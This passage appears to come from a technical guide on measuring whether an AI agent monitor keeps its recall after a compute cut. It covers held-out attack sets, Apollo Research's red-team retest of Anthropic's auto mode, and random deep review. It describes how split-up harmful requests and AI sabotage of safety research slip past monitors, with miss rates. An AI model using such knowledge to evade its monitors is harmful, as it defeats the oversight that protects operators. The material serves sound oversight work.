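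This test also shows little about the monitor. With permission checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which is less than one success in 720 attempts, so a much weaker monitor would probably have had a perfect score too. To measure a monitor's recall, the operator needs transcripts in which the agent carries out the harmful action.

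### Recall within each group

The operator should compare recall separately for each kind of harm and for short and long transcripts, since a cut can leave the average almost unchanged while greatly reducing recall for one group. This takes more cases. If the operator splits 680 cases per setting evenly among four kinds of harm, each kind has 170. If each setting is tested on a separate set of cases, that is enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 79%, but not a much smaller one.

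Checking many groups also produces false positives. If nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of showing at least one significant difference. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a method that searches for the types of question a language model gets wrong most often. The researchers shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern the method found had to be false. In one setup, it still reported a pattern in 22.6% of trials. Requiring the pattern to appear again in data held back from the search reduced this to 8.4%.

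An operator who sees recall fall in one group should test that group again on new cases. It is sensible to restore the group's old compute budget in the meantime, because restoring it unnecessarily only costs money.

A blocking monitor can also become slower to flag harm without missing more of it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives credit for a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. When users had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the best monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at flagging them at the right time. If a cut delays the first flag until after the agent has sent a customer database outside the company, recall stays the same even though the flag comes too late to prevent the leak.

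### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research's work with Anthropic on auto mode is a good template for such a test, although its purpose was to strengthen the monitor. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly with the extra facts described earlier, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic could not access.

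On this held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out result is better evidence because Anthropic could adjust the monitor to the shared attacks. If the miss rate on the held-out set also started at 12%, the reported changes would have lowered it to about 7.8%. By the formula for shared cases, reliably detecting an improvement of that size takes about 330 attacks, and Anthropic doesn't report how many Apollo used. It also doesn't report whether auto mode blocked more harmless actions afterwards, so a lower threshold may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic warns that 7% is the miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks, not on real traffic.

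Operators often reword a monitor's prompt after a cut until recall recovers on their test cases, so they need a held-out set that the people adjusting the prompt never see. Apollo expects new monitor versions to trigger further tests. A lower effort setting or a tighter token cap should count as a new version, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

### Deep review after the change

Once the cut is in place, the operator can have a more thorough monitor, or a person, review a random share of the actions that the cheap monitor passed. If N actions passed, and reviewing m of them turns up x harmful ones, the estimated number of misses is

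N × x / m

In the example fleet, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate passes about 990,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Reviewing a random 1% of the passed actions at 4.5 cents each costs about $445 a day. On average, the sample contains one missed harmful action every ten days.

A day in which the reviews find no misses is therefore almost no reassurance. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed as many as 300 harmful actions that day, so with 90 confirmed catches, the operator could conclude only that recall was at least 23%. Over 30 days at 90% recall, the reviews would find about three misses, which would put recall at 78% or higher. If the cut had lowered recall to 50%, they would find about 15 in the same time, enough to show that recall had fallen. A fall to 85% would raise the expected number only from 3 to 4.5, an increase the operator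 couldn't distinguish from chance. Only the planted cases can reveal a moderate decline like this.

These figures assume that deep review makes no mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors' final reports rated sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and in 17 of 49 honest ones. At a threshold of 70%, the reports flagged 12 sabotaged projects and 10 honest ones. Reviewers who find only 55% of the harm will underestimate the misses by almost half, and their false alarms can easily outnumber their real finds, so someone else has to check each flag. If the deep monitor is the same model reasoning for longer, it may also miss the same harm as the low-compute monitor.

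The operator can find more misses by concentrating the reviews on actions that scored just below the threshold, then correcting the estimate with weights like Pinterest's. Mohl and colleagues used this weighting when they checked their monitors against human reviewers. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests. One monitor caught 9 of the 10 confirmed tool failures in the reviewed sample, but its weighted recall was 74%, with a plausible range from 42% to 100%. A single miss can lower the estimate this much if it comes from a large group of transcripts and people reviewed only a few of them.

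Some of the cases for deep review should still be chosen completely at random, because a monitor that no longer detects some kind of harm will give it low scores.

The operator also has to choose the right error rate to track. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers methods for controlling either the share of all decisions that are uncorrected errors or the miss rate (false negative rate). Its guarantee for the share of uncorrected errors is strong even when errors are rare. But when harm is rare, that share, like plain accuracy, can look good even if the monitor misses most of the harm, so the operator has to track the miss rate.

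Checking the count every day raises the chance of a false alarm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) addresses this with a running test on safety classifiers whose traffic changes. Each error raises a score, the score falls while errors occur at their normal rate, and the test raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. The researchers set the limits to allow a 30% chance of at least one false alarm over 19,000 items. An operator could apply the same test to the misses that deep review finds, and set the limit according to how disruptive a false alarm would be.

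### Signs that the budget is too small

An increase in missing or unfinished verdicts is the easiest sign to spot, and the operator should record it separately for short and long transcripts. A smaller budget isn't always the cause. On one examination subject, Huang and colleagues found that 827 of a model's 828 unreadable answers were real answers, labelled with Chinese characters that the model had copied from an example in the prompt. Rewording the prompt raised the model's accuracy on the benchmark from 58.2% to 83.9%.

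Raising the token limit doesn't always fix unreadable answers either. In a test on accounting and audit law, doubling a model's limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens reduced unreadable answers only from 15.9% to 14.0%. The higher limit made 130 answers readable but made 103 others unreadable, so an operator who tracked only the total would have missed most of these changes.

Another warning sign is that more scores bunch at the top and bottom of the scale than before the cut. The operator can check for this by running the old and new settings on the same traffic. If recall drops more steeply with transcript length than it did before, this suggests that the monitor no longer has enough compute for long sessions, even if its average recall looks fine.

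The number of confirmed alarms is a better guide to whether the monitor still detects harm than the total number of alarms. The example monitor raises about 10,090 alarms a day, of which 90 are real, so the total would fall by less than 1% even if it stopped detecting harm altogether. A drop in confirmed alarms from 90 a day to 45 would be obvious within a day or two, but noticing a drop from 90 to 85 would take about 55 days of records before the cut and another 55 after it.

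Confirmed alarms can also fall because the agents are doing less harm. If deep review of actions the monitor passed also finds less harm, that is the likelier explanation. If it finds as much harm as before or more, the monitor is probably missing harm it used to catch. In that case, the operator should restore the old setting while looking for the cause.
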